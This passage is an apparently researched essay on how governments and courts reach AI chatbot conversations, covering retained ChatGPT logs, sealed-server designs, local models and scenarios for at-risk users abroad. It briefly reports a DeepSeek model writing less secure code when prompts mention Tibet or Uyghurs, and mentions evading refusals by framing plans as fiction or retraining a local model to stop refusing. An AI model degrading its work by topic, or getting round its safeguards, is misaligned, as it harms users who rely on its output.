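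OpenAI's servers may therefore still hold chats that a gay man in Kampala deleted in June 2025. OpenAI says it stores this data separately, that only a small legal and security team can open it, and that the team may use it only to meet legal obligations. Complying with a valid American warrant is one such obligation. No public case shows investigators using a warrant to get chats from this store.

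The stipulation has another exception that could affect journalists. The publishers listed nearly 90 web domains, and OpenAI agreed to keep the output of accounts associated with them from then on, wherever the users are. Most of the sites are obscure, but the list includes the *Deccan Herald*, an Indian newspaper, and Nigeria's *Tribune Online*. A reporter at either outlet who deletes a chat about a source can't assume that OpenAI has erased it.

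### From 20 million chats to 108 million

The publishers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion of them. The dispute then narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out chats from business, education and API customers.

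OpenAI offered to produce only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones the police tap. He also relied on the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the restrictions on who could see the chats. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about voluntary sharing in *Chatrie* that June, but that case concerned a police search and doesn't control what companies must produce in a lawsuit.

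On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes her order. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Wang left the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details.

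OpenAI says it has complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations. Because the sample was random, it presumably includes chats from people in many countries, few of whom will ever know their chats were included. OpenAI also says that Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case.

For an at-risk user, giving chats to the publishers' lawyers is probably less dangerous than retaining them. The lawyers get the chats without names, under controls meant to stop them copying irrelevant material, and have no reason to look for dissidents. But software can remove a phone number more reliably than it can remove the identifying details in a story. If a woman describes her arrest outside a certain courthouse on a certain day, the police there can identify her without her name.

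In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the wider case was still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November.

### Servers that their owner can't look into

A court can order a company to keep a chat only if the company can access it. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server and on the server's disk. But the server has to decrypt the prompt to answer it, and the company's engineers can read it then. With confidential computing, the server decrypts the prompt only inside a sealed environment whose memory the engineers can't inspect.

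Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process itself. It works roughly like this:

1. When a server starts, its security chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is running. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprint and the server's public encryption key with a secret key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is an "attestation".
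2. Apple publishes the fingerprints of its approved software in a public log that it can add to but can't quietly edit. Outside researchers can download the software and examine it.
3. The iPhone checks the attestation against the log. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone refuses to send the prompt.
4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only servers that passed the check can read it. It sends the prompt through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address from Apple.
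5. The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the reply and deletes both. Apple's staff have no way to log in and watch.

Meta brought a similar design to chatbot conversations on 13 May 2026 with Incognito Chat, a WhatsApp mode for its assistant, Meta AI. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the company told users it doesn't save these chats and that messages disappear by default. Meta also plans a "Side Chat", which would let the assistant help with a conversation between people, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*.

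If the system works as Meta describes, an American warrant for a user's past incognito chats would produce no text, even though Meta is an American company. It might still produce some non-content data, since ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) says WhatsApp can see that a person has used the mode. Someone with access to the user's unlocked phone could also read the messages until they disappear.

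### Ways around the seal

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published an attack on the Intel and AMD chips that many sealed servers use. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so the researchers could match patterns and work out secret keys, including some used to sign attestations. An attacker with one of those signing keys can present an ordinary, readable machine as a sealed one. The researchers didn't attack Apple's own chips.

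Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their designs stop physical attacks. That is fair, but the limitation affects users because the provider has physical access to its own servers, as do police who raid a data centre. The country where the server is located therefore still matters, since a sealed server in Dubai is more exposed to the Emirati government than an identical one in Dublin. Apple's relay reduces this risk because an attacker who has compromised one machine can't easily direct a particular person's prompts to it.

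The user also has to trust whoever writes the software. The public log would expose a change to the server's software, but the phone app handles every prompt before encrypting it, and an altered app could send a second copy elsewhere. Meta writes both the app and the server software, so a government that could compel Meta to alter the app wouldn't need to break the hardware. Researchers might notice the change, especially if every user got the same update. The user has to trust the chip makers too, most of which are American.

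Christakis calls the WhatsApp mode the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise". Apple arguably did this earlier, though for shorter tasks than a long personal conversation. Users of both systems still rely on the company's promise not to change the design, but breaking that promise takes more work and leaves more evidence than opening a database.

### Using DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek

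A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can download them and run the models with other software on their own computer, even without an internet connection. A Uyghur activist in Munich could use a DeepSeek model this way without sending anything to the company in Hangzhou. Chinese officials could not get her chats through the laws that oblige companies to hand over data, because no company would have them.

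Few people can run the largest models at home. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. DeepSeek also released smaller models that it trained to imitate R1. One with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes if the user compresses each weight to half a byte. It runs on a decent laptop but gives noticeably worse answers than R1.

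Police would then look for the chats on the activist's laptop. Many programs for running models save the chat history by default, so police who seize the machine may find everything in one folder. Encrypting the disk helps, but some countries punish people who refuse to give up a password. Britain can jail them for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. If she lets the model search the web, her queries go to a search company.

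The weights can't send her chats to China on their own, since they are only numbers. But some older file formats for weights can carry hidden code that runs when the file is opened, so she should use a format that can't. She should also get the program that runs the model from a source she trusts.

A DeepSeek model also keeps the effects of its training wherever it runs, so it may repeat the Chinese government's line on Tibet or decline to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike didn't show that anyone had intended this, but an activist who used that code on her organisation's website could still expose her supporters.

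Most people who want the full model will use a hosting company, which then becomes the provider. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 within weeks of its release, and American authorities can use a warrant to obtain what they keep. A French host with its own servers in France and no American business would be subject mainly to French and EU law. Privacy also depends on whether the host keeps logs and whether it runs the model itself. Some services are brokers that pass prompts to whichever company is cheapest, which may be DeepSeek.

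### Britain's notices to Apple

Since 2025, Apple and the British government have been fighting over whether a state can order a company to remove this kind of protection. The case concerns iCloud, but the same law could apply to some AI chats.

Apple normally keeps a copy of the keys to a user's iCloud data, so it can unlock the data for police. If the user turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most of that data exist only on the user's devices, and Apple cannot give police a readable copy of the data those keys protect, even under a warrant.

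In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a notice doesn't authorise surveillance by itself. It ensures that a company can assist when a warrant arrives, and it can require the company to remove encryption the company has applied. Before issuing a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company can ask for a review and then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. It is not allowed to tell the public about the notice.

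The notice became known only through a leak. That February, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users and gave existing ones time to turn it off. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* suggests that this may have satisfied the notice for those users, since Apple could now unlock their data.

The notice covered iCloud users' data worldwide, whether or not they used the feature, according to a tribunal document based on "assumed facts" and reported by Computer Weekly. Britain was thus claiming power over, for example, a Kenyan's photos, although it was neither Apple's home country nor the Kenyan's. It had leverage over Apple because the company did business in Britain.

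American politicians objected, and on 19 August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Within months the Home Office issued another notice, reportedly covering only users in Britain. That limit plainly makes the demand better for the Kenyan, at least for now, though EFF (2025) argues that it doesn't make the demand any better. EFF's worry makes more sense in the long term, because once Apple has built a way in for one government, others can ask for the same.

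Liberty (2026) reports that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025 and that Apple filed a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served a notice on Apple. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret Apple notice* quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about the notice. Its contents remain secret. The two sides hope for a hearing in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful.

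A government spokesperson answered that Apple has lawfully helped police and intelligence agencies pursue criminals for years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. That is true of data Apple has always been able to unlock, but the dispute is over whether Apple may offer storage it cannot unlock.

WhatsApp's Incognito Chat is an obvious candidate for a similar notice, and the tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to intervene in Apple's first case. If Britain served one, Meta would struggle to comply secretly by changing its servers, because the new software's fingerprint would have to appear in the public log. It would be easier for Meta to withdraw the mode from Britain, which would leave British users with ordinary chats that Meta can read. Withdrawal would not reveal old incognito chats, because Meta never kept them.

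A notice would achieve much less against the activist in Munich, or someone like her in Manchester, who runs the model on her own laptop. The notice has to go to a company that can remove the protection, and no company operates her model. The British government would have to seize the laptop, hack it or demand her password.

### If nobody can read the chats

Police forces have long argued that end-to-end encryption hampers investigations of serious crimes, including child abuse. The objection is stronger for chatbots in one respect, because a person who receives an encrypted threat can report it, but no other person is present in an AI chat that the provider can't read. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used such a mode, OpenAI's employees could not have debated whether to warn anyone. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* adds that outsiders can't easily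 examine how an AI system behaves if even its maker can't see the conversations. A model might encourage suicidal users for months before anyone noticed.

One reply is that the model can protect people without revealing anything about their chats to the company. It can refuse to help plan an attack, and it can direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. Developers can also test the model thoroughly before release, and users can choose to report a bad answer.

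These measures depend on how well the model works. A user who disguises a plan as fiction may get past them, and the company won't see patterns across many chats or recognise a banned user who has returned. A model running on a laptop offers even less protection, because its owner can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

The company could instead have software in the app or the sealed server check each chat and report the dangerous ones. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on users' devices for child abuse images, but dropped it the next year after heavy criticism. Critics feared that governments would demand searches for other material too. The same concern applies to chats, because software that can detect a murder plot can also be set to detect blasphemy.

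A company that can read chats may still fail to prevent harm, as OpenAI did when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because better rules can help only if the company can read the chats they apply to.

Christakis proposes a middle course called "Sealed Mode", in which providers would strongly protect conversations about subjects like health and wellbeing and leave the rest of the service unchanged. It suits people who want to ask about an illness, a pregnancy or their sexuality, and whose main danger may be their own government. A provider could further reduce the risk of misuse by preventing the sealed version from acting outside the chat, so that it could answer questions but couldn't order chemicals or break into a computer. Some users would still misuse it, and nobody would know how many.

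## When a government seeks its own citizens' chats from abroad

Few people use chats that the provider can't read or run a model on their own laptop. Most people who fear their own government use ordinary services that keep readable records, and rely on a company abroad not to hand them over. Governments have pursued critics through foreign email, social media and video-call companies for over twenty years, often without a treaty request.

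### Yahoo, Twitter and Zoom

On 20 April 2004, Shi Tao, an editor at a business newspaper in the Chinese city of Changsha, used his Yahoo account to tell a group in New York about a government directive. The directive banned journalists from covering the coming anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. Two days later, the Beijing State Security Bureau demanded information from Yahoo's office there, and Yahoo supplied it. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

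The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005) quotes the verdict, which cites customer information from Yahoo's Hong Kong company. That information matched an IP address at 11:32 that night to a phone number at Shi's newspaper. All of it was non-content data, which American law still lets providers give to foreign police.

Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang said the company had to obey local law and would not put its employees at risk. Its general counsel told Congress in 2006 that Yahoo had not known what the investigation was about. In July 2007 the human rights group Dui Hua published the Chinese order, which cited a suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". Lantos (2007), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said any reasonable person who received that order would have known it concerned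 a dissident. He also complained that Yahoo had no American lawyers in Beijing and no way for its headquarters to review Chinese demands.

Yahoo's executives said they could not ask employees in China to refuse a lawful demand, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! defends China user data handover at US House hearing* (2007). The employees might have gone to prison for refusing, which is a serious concern and a good reason to keep data where local employees can't retrieve it.

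Saudi Arabia got data from Twitter by recruiting its employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes how Saudi officials and a go-between allegedly persuaded Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah to look up the email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and dates of birth of the kingdom's critics between November 2014 and May 2015. Raymond (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* that prosecutors said Abouammo received a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000 for information about two dissidents.

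The day after Twitter's managers confronted him, Alzabarah left the United States and went back to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* announced his sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one of his convictions, for faking an invoice to mislead the FBI, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

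Twitter had not agreed to help Saudi Arabia, and the two men broke its rules. A provider with a strict policy on government requests can still lose data to a government that bribes or threatens an employee who has access to it. AI companies can reduce this risk by limiting who can look up an account and recording every lookup, but users have no good way to check how well a company does this.

Zoom was vulnerable both because an employee served the Chinese government and because he worked within that government's reach. Xinjiang Jin, whom American prosecutors charged in 2020, was Zoom's main contact for Chinese police and intelligence services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* says he sometimes gave them the names, email addresses and IP addresses of users outside China. Axios' *U.S. charges against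 Zoom executive highlight tech's China problem* (2020) adds that he sent data on some users in the United States directly to the Ministry of State Security.

Prosecutors also accuse Jin and others of shutting down at least four meetings that commemorated the massacre and were hosted on American servers. His alleged accomplices opened accounts in dissidents' names and fabricated evidence that the hosts supported terrorism or distributed child pornography. Jin then allegedly used this evidence to persuade executives in the United States to end meetings and close accounts. A government can exploit a provider's safety rules in this way by faking violations.

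According to prosecutors, Chinese authorities temporarily detained at least one person who had planned to speak, and visited a participant's relatives in China and told them to make the participant stop criticising the government. These remain allegations, but NBC New York reports that Zoom's investigation supported part of the account. Jin was not in American custody when prosecutors announced the charges. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that few global technology companies have published their exchanges with Chinese authorities about censorship, so it is hard to say how unusual Jin's job was.

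### Refusing to identify a critic

Governments also ask openly for their critics' names, and companies sometimes refuse. In the second half of 2025, a Greek law-enforcement agency asked Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, about a news site that covers Greek politics and court cases, saying the site kept defaming a high-ranking official. A Malaysian agency wanted detailed information about the user behind a site on Malaysia's political economy, alleging that the author spread "offensive, false, and misleading" material. Automattic gave no information to either agency.

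Automattic received 44 government requests in those six months. It produced at least some data for 90% of the 20 American requests and for none of the 24 from other countries, which included five from India and four from Brazil, as well as requests from Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The refusals therefore don't show that Automattic has a special policy for critics. It may simply require legal process that binds it, and the Malaysian agency had supplied no valid legal process. A foreign government's request that reached Automattic as an American warrant would presumably be counted as American in the table.

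A chatbot company could refuse the Malaysian request just as easily, but the Greek one would now be harder to refuse. Since August 2026, a Greek prosecutor has been able to order a provider's representative elsewhere in the EU to identify a user in any criminal case, and the representative's host country gets no copy of the order. Slander is still a crime in Greece. If the EU's rules cover chatbots, a provider that refused to identify the journalist behind an account would risk a fine, and authorities outside Greece might not review the order unless the provider objected.

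A government that expects a provider to refuse its request can impersonate another authority. In February 2026 OpenAI described a campaign against critics of the Chinese government that involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. In one case, NDTV reports, the campaign used forged US county court documents to press social media platforms to remove a dissident's account. A similar forgery could also be used to demand the account owner's name.

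Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew about a Chinese influence campaign because someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on it. Few people will sympathise with the user, but an American company then published an account of what a foreign official had typed to its chatbot in confidence.

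### Where chat logs have actually surfaced

TechSpot reports that a *Washington Post* review found 12 public court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations, and that the true number is probably higher. Many of the known examples concern ordinary crimes. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes a Florida murder suspect who allegedly asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a garbage bag, and then asked, "How would they find out".

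There seems to be no English-language report of a foreign AI company giving a user's own government the chats of a dissident, a blasphemy suspect or a woman seeking an abortion. Cases involving gay users are harder to rule out, since defendants have strong reasons to avoid publicity. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because police who learned a name from a provider might never say so in court, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which countries' governments send them requests.

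The closest documented case is from the Chinese province of Gansu, where police detained a man surnamed Hong in 2023 over a false story that a train crash had killed nine people. He had reached ChatGPT through a VPN and used it to rewrite viral news articles. Free Malaysia Today's *China makes first arrest over AI-generated fake news* (2023) reports that police traced 25 accounts on a Baidu blogging platform to his company, and Fortune (2023) adds that they then raided his home for evidence. None of the published reports mentions data from OpenAI.

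Hong, who was not a dissident, told investigators that friends had shown him how to make money from clicks, according to The Star (2023). But police accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that China also uses against critics. A dissident who wrote an essay with ChatGPT and posted it on a Chinese platform could be caught in the same way, however well OpenAI protected the chat.

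In the best-known abortion case, the police and the company holding the messages were in the same country. Jezebel's *Is It Safe to Talk About Abortion on Facebook?* recounts that a friend reported a Nebraska teenager in 2022, and police served Meta with a warrant for her Facebook messages. Bloomberg's *Facebook user's private messages lead to abortion charges in US state* notes that the warrant, which concerned offences such as the illegal burial of a stillborn baby, didn't mention abortion. Police added abortion charges weeks later based on the messages. The teenager and her mother both pleaded guilty to some of the charges.

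A reviewer at Meta who looked for the word "abortion" would have found no reason to object. Reviewers at an AI company would have the same problem with a foreign demand, and would know less about the country that sent it. The case Bloomberg reported was also unusual at the time. The 19th (2023) found only one other American abortion case in the previous year that used such data, a Texas lawsuit in which a man relied on text messages he had allegedly found on his ex-wife's phone.

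Russian and Belarusian security services often get messages without a provider's help. The Insider quotes a man whose phone was taken when he was detained. An officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, then read aloud his messages with a friend and asked him about them. *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025), by the group Political Prisoners. Memorial, lists where the Russian security services look for people to entrap, including anti-war posts, intercepted Telegram messages and online searches about the Free Russia Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine. A chatbot that searches the web could, in principle, send someone asking about the Legion to a fake recruitment page.

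In news reports about Belarusians arrested for writing to a "chatbot", the word often means an automated Telegram account that collects messages. An opposition project used one to gather sightings of Russian troops. According to Militarnyi's *Belarus Arrests Citizen After Telegram Bot Breach Exposes Informants*, security forces found a link from 2022 that still let them read old messages, and they soon detained a man who had worked at an oil refinery.

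Pozirk's *Update on arrests, trials, politically-motivated persecution* reports that police in Minsk have also run a fake opposition bot and arrested a man who allegedly answered it. They could do the same with an AI model. A police force that launched a free "support chatbot" for gay people would be the provider, so it would not need to ask anyone for the chats.

### Is a distant provider safer?

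The main argument for choosing a distant provider is that it keeps a user's secrets from the government that can arrest him. A man in Kampala who uses an American chatbot, for example, confides in a company whose own government can't arrest him. The argument assumes that the US government won't pass his chats to Uganda, that the company has no presence there, and that neither he nor his family comes under US jurisdiction.

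The provider's home state sometimes shares what it learns. The FBI's tips to Brazil and France both led to arrests, and both began with a user's violent words. American intelligence agencies have orders not to collect information to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people for their sexual orientation, so they are less likely to help Uganda find gay men. Still, most users are safe from sharing mainly because the home state doesn't know about them, and a reported threat or a request from Uganda's government would change that.

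A company's staff can also help a foreign government without any decision by their own. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers break into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied this, and the newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had ordered it.

Footholds are harder to rule out than they look because they can include contractors, who are less visible than a sales office. The agents who threatened Google's executive in Moscow showed how a government can exploit a visible foothold. In June 2025, the Russian outlet iStories reported that people who maintain much of Telegram's server infrastructure had ties to Russian intelligence agencies, and raised the concern that they might have access to users' data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites this report alongside another group's finding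 that the FSB had intercepted Telegram messages, though seized phones might explain some of those cases.

A company with no staff in a country this year may open an office there in two years, and the old chats will still be on its servers unless the user has deleted them.

The argument about travel and family depends on which government the user fears. A Ugandan trader who uses DeepSeek and buys goods in Guangzhou is in China several times a year, but the Chinese government probably has no interest in what his chats reveal about his love life. His friend who campaigns for Tibet has more reason to worry. American agencies may search intelligence data to vet foreigners who want to visit, so a visa application can give an American official access to an old conversation.

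Exiles live far from the government they fear but often keep ties to the country it rules. The Zoom complaint describes police visiting relatives in China. Pozirk reported in a September bulletin that Belarusian authorities had stepped up reprisals against people returning from abroad. Using a foreign provider does not protect an exile who lands in Minsk with the chats on her phone.

So the argument is sound for someone who doesn't attract the home state's attention and whose own police can get the text only through the provider. It is weak when police want only a name, and it fails when they have the phone.

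### One man and four services

Suppose the man in Kampala has asked a chatbot how to meet other men and whether to tell his brother that he is gay. Uganda punishes gay sex with life imprisonment. Police have arrested a friend of his and found the man's email address and the name of the chatbot on the friend's phone.

**An American service with no presence in Uganda.** If he uses ChatGPT, the police can ask for the chats through the US government, but that should fail because his conduct is legal in the US. They can also ask OpenAI directly for the name behind the email address, which American law allows it to disclose. OpenAI's human rights test ought to prevent that if the police state their real reason. A request that alleges fraud is more dangerous. OpenAI normally warns users before it discloses their data, and it may tell them when a government asks it to preserve data, which could give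 him an earlier warning.

A user can reduce the risk of having his name disclosed by not giving the service his real name, phone number or bank card, though his IP address may still identify him.

**The same service with chats stored in Uganda.** OpenAI doesn't offer storage in Uganda, but a Ugandan localization law could require it. The government's access would depend largely on who held the encryption keys. If only staff in California held them, police who seized the servers might get nothing readable, and American law, if it covers chatbots, would still bar OpenAI from disclosing the chats. If a Ugandan company ran the servers and held the keys, a Ugandan court could order it to produce everything, and the police could threaten its technicians.

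This problem could already arise in the United Arab Emirates, where gay sex can also lead to prosecution and OpenAI offers organisations local storage.

**A Chinese service.** The Chinese government's power over DeepSeek doesn't by itself put this man in much danger, because China doesn't punish gay sex and has no obvious reason to look for him.

His risk depends on how China would respond to a request from Uganda. DeepSeek is not allowed to give foreign police even a name without official approval, so on paper his identity is better protected than it is at OpenAI. China could refuse because his conduct is not a crime there. But it could also agree, and no court independent of the Communist Party would review the decision. The officials deciding may value a favour from Uganda more than his privacy.

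**A Ugandan service.** A company in Kampala must obey Ugandan courts, and no foreign official will examine the order. Domestic companies don't always comply at once. Russia's FSB demanded round-the-clock access to Alisa, the voice assistant made by the Russian company Yandex. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Yandex sent no one to the court hearing and lost. A large company can survive losing a case like that, but a start-up with ten employees and one office probably can't risk resisting at all.

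Many local chatbots are simple interfaces to a foreign model. If the Kampala company sends his prompts to OpenAI through its API, OpenAI may see them too, but the police will go to the local company, which knows his name and probably keeps a log.

| How Ugandan police might get the data | American service, no local presence | American service with local storage | Chinese service | Ugandan service |
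|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a Ugandan order for the chats | American law forbids disclosure, if it covers chatbots | Same, unless a local company holds the keys | Needs Chinese approval | Works |
| Ask the provider's government for the chats | Should fail | Should fail | China may refuse but need not | Unnecessary |
| Ask only for a name and IP address | The company decides | The company decides, under more pressure | Needs Chinese approval | Works |
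| Seize servers or threaten staff | Nothing to seize | Works if someone local can read the data | Nothing to seize, if it has no local presence | Works |
| Recruit an employee | Possible but difficult | Easier | Possible but difficult | Easy |
| Search his phone or use an informer | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| *Another government that could read the chats* | United States | United States | China | Any country where the company rents servers or buys its model |

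The American service without a Ugandan presence protects his chats best. If only his name is at stake, the choice between relying on OpenAI's judgment and relying on the Chinese government's is closer, though OpenAI has at least published the test it applies. None of the services can protect him if his friend tells the police about him or if his phone is unlocked when they arrest him, and these dangers are more familiar. Police in Egypt, for example, have long used fake dating profiles to trap gay men and have searched their phones for evidence.

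### A migrant in the United States

A Honduran woman in Houston who has overstayed her visa might have told ChatGPT when she arrived, where she works and that she has no permit. The US government has power over both her and OpenAI, so distance doesn't protect her.

Immigration officers can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval for records relevant to enforcing immigration law. If the company refuses, the officers have to ask a federal court to enforce it. The subpoena can cover a user's name, payment details, session times and IP addresses. Evening logins from one IP address may be enough for an agency to find someone it wants to deport.

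The chats are better protected because OpenAI demands a search warrant for them. A search warrant requires probable cause of a crime, and overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation. The "administrative warrants" that immigration officers sign for arrests don't meet this requirement, because no judge issues them. But entering the country illegally and returning after deportation are crimes, so agents could get a warrant for some migrants' chats.

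They might also get her chats while investigating someone else. Homeland Security Investigations, which obtained the Maine warrant for ChatGPT data, is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. A warrant in a criminal case against her employer could produce messages that interest the agency's deportation officers. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings, though it left room for an exception for the worst violations.

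She has some advantages over the man in Kampala. American intelligence agencies can't target her under Section 702 while she is in the United States, and she has a much better claim to Fourth Amendment protection than a foreigner abroad. OpenAI should tell her about a subpoena unless the law forbids it. She could then ask a federal judge to block it, though she may be too frightened to go to court.

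The company might also report her. In the autumn of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* counted at least three chatbot conversations that had reached the police since August. It quotes an Anthropic privacy policy that allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to a person "or to property", which covers more than threats to life. If an angry message about an immigration office led to her arrest, the police would normally take her fingerprints, and the immigration authorities could use them to find her even if prosecutors dropped the case.

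A foreign provider would protect a Honduran in Houston from American immigration officers better than an American one would. A French company with no American business or American host would be outside the reach of an immigration subpoena, and mutual legal assistance treaties wouldn't normally help the agency, because they deal with crimes and deportation is a civil matter. Even DeepSeek might protect her better than ChatGPT does, since China forbids it to answer the officers' requests without approval and has little reason to take an interest in her.

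A Chinese asylum seeker in Los Angeles faces risks with both Chinese and American providers. DeepSeek would store her story in China, where the police can visit her parents. ChatGPT would leave it with a company that must obey the US government, which is deciding whether she can stay. She already has to tell that government her story, so the main risk with ChatGPT is what else she typed, such as an early draft with different dates or a question about working without a permit.
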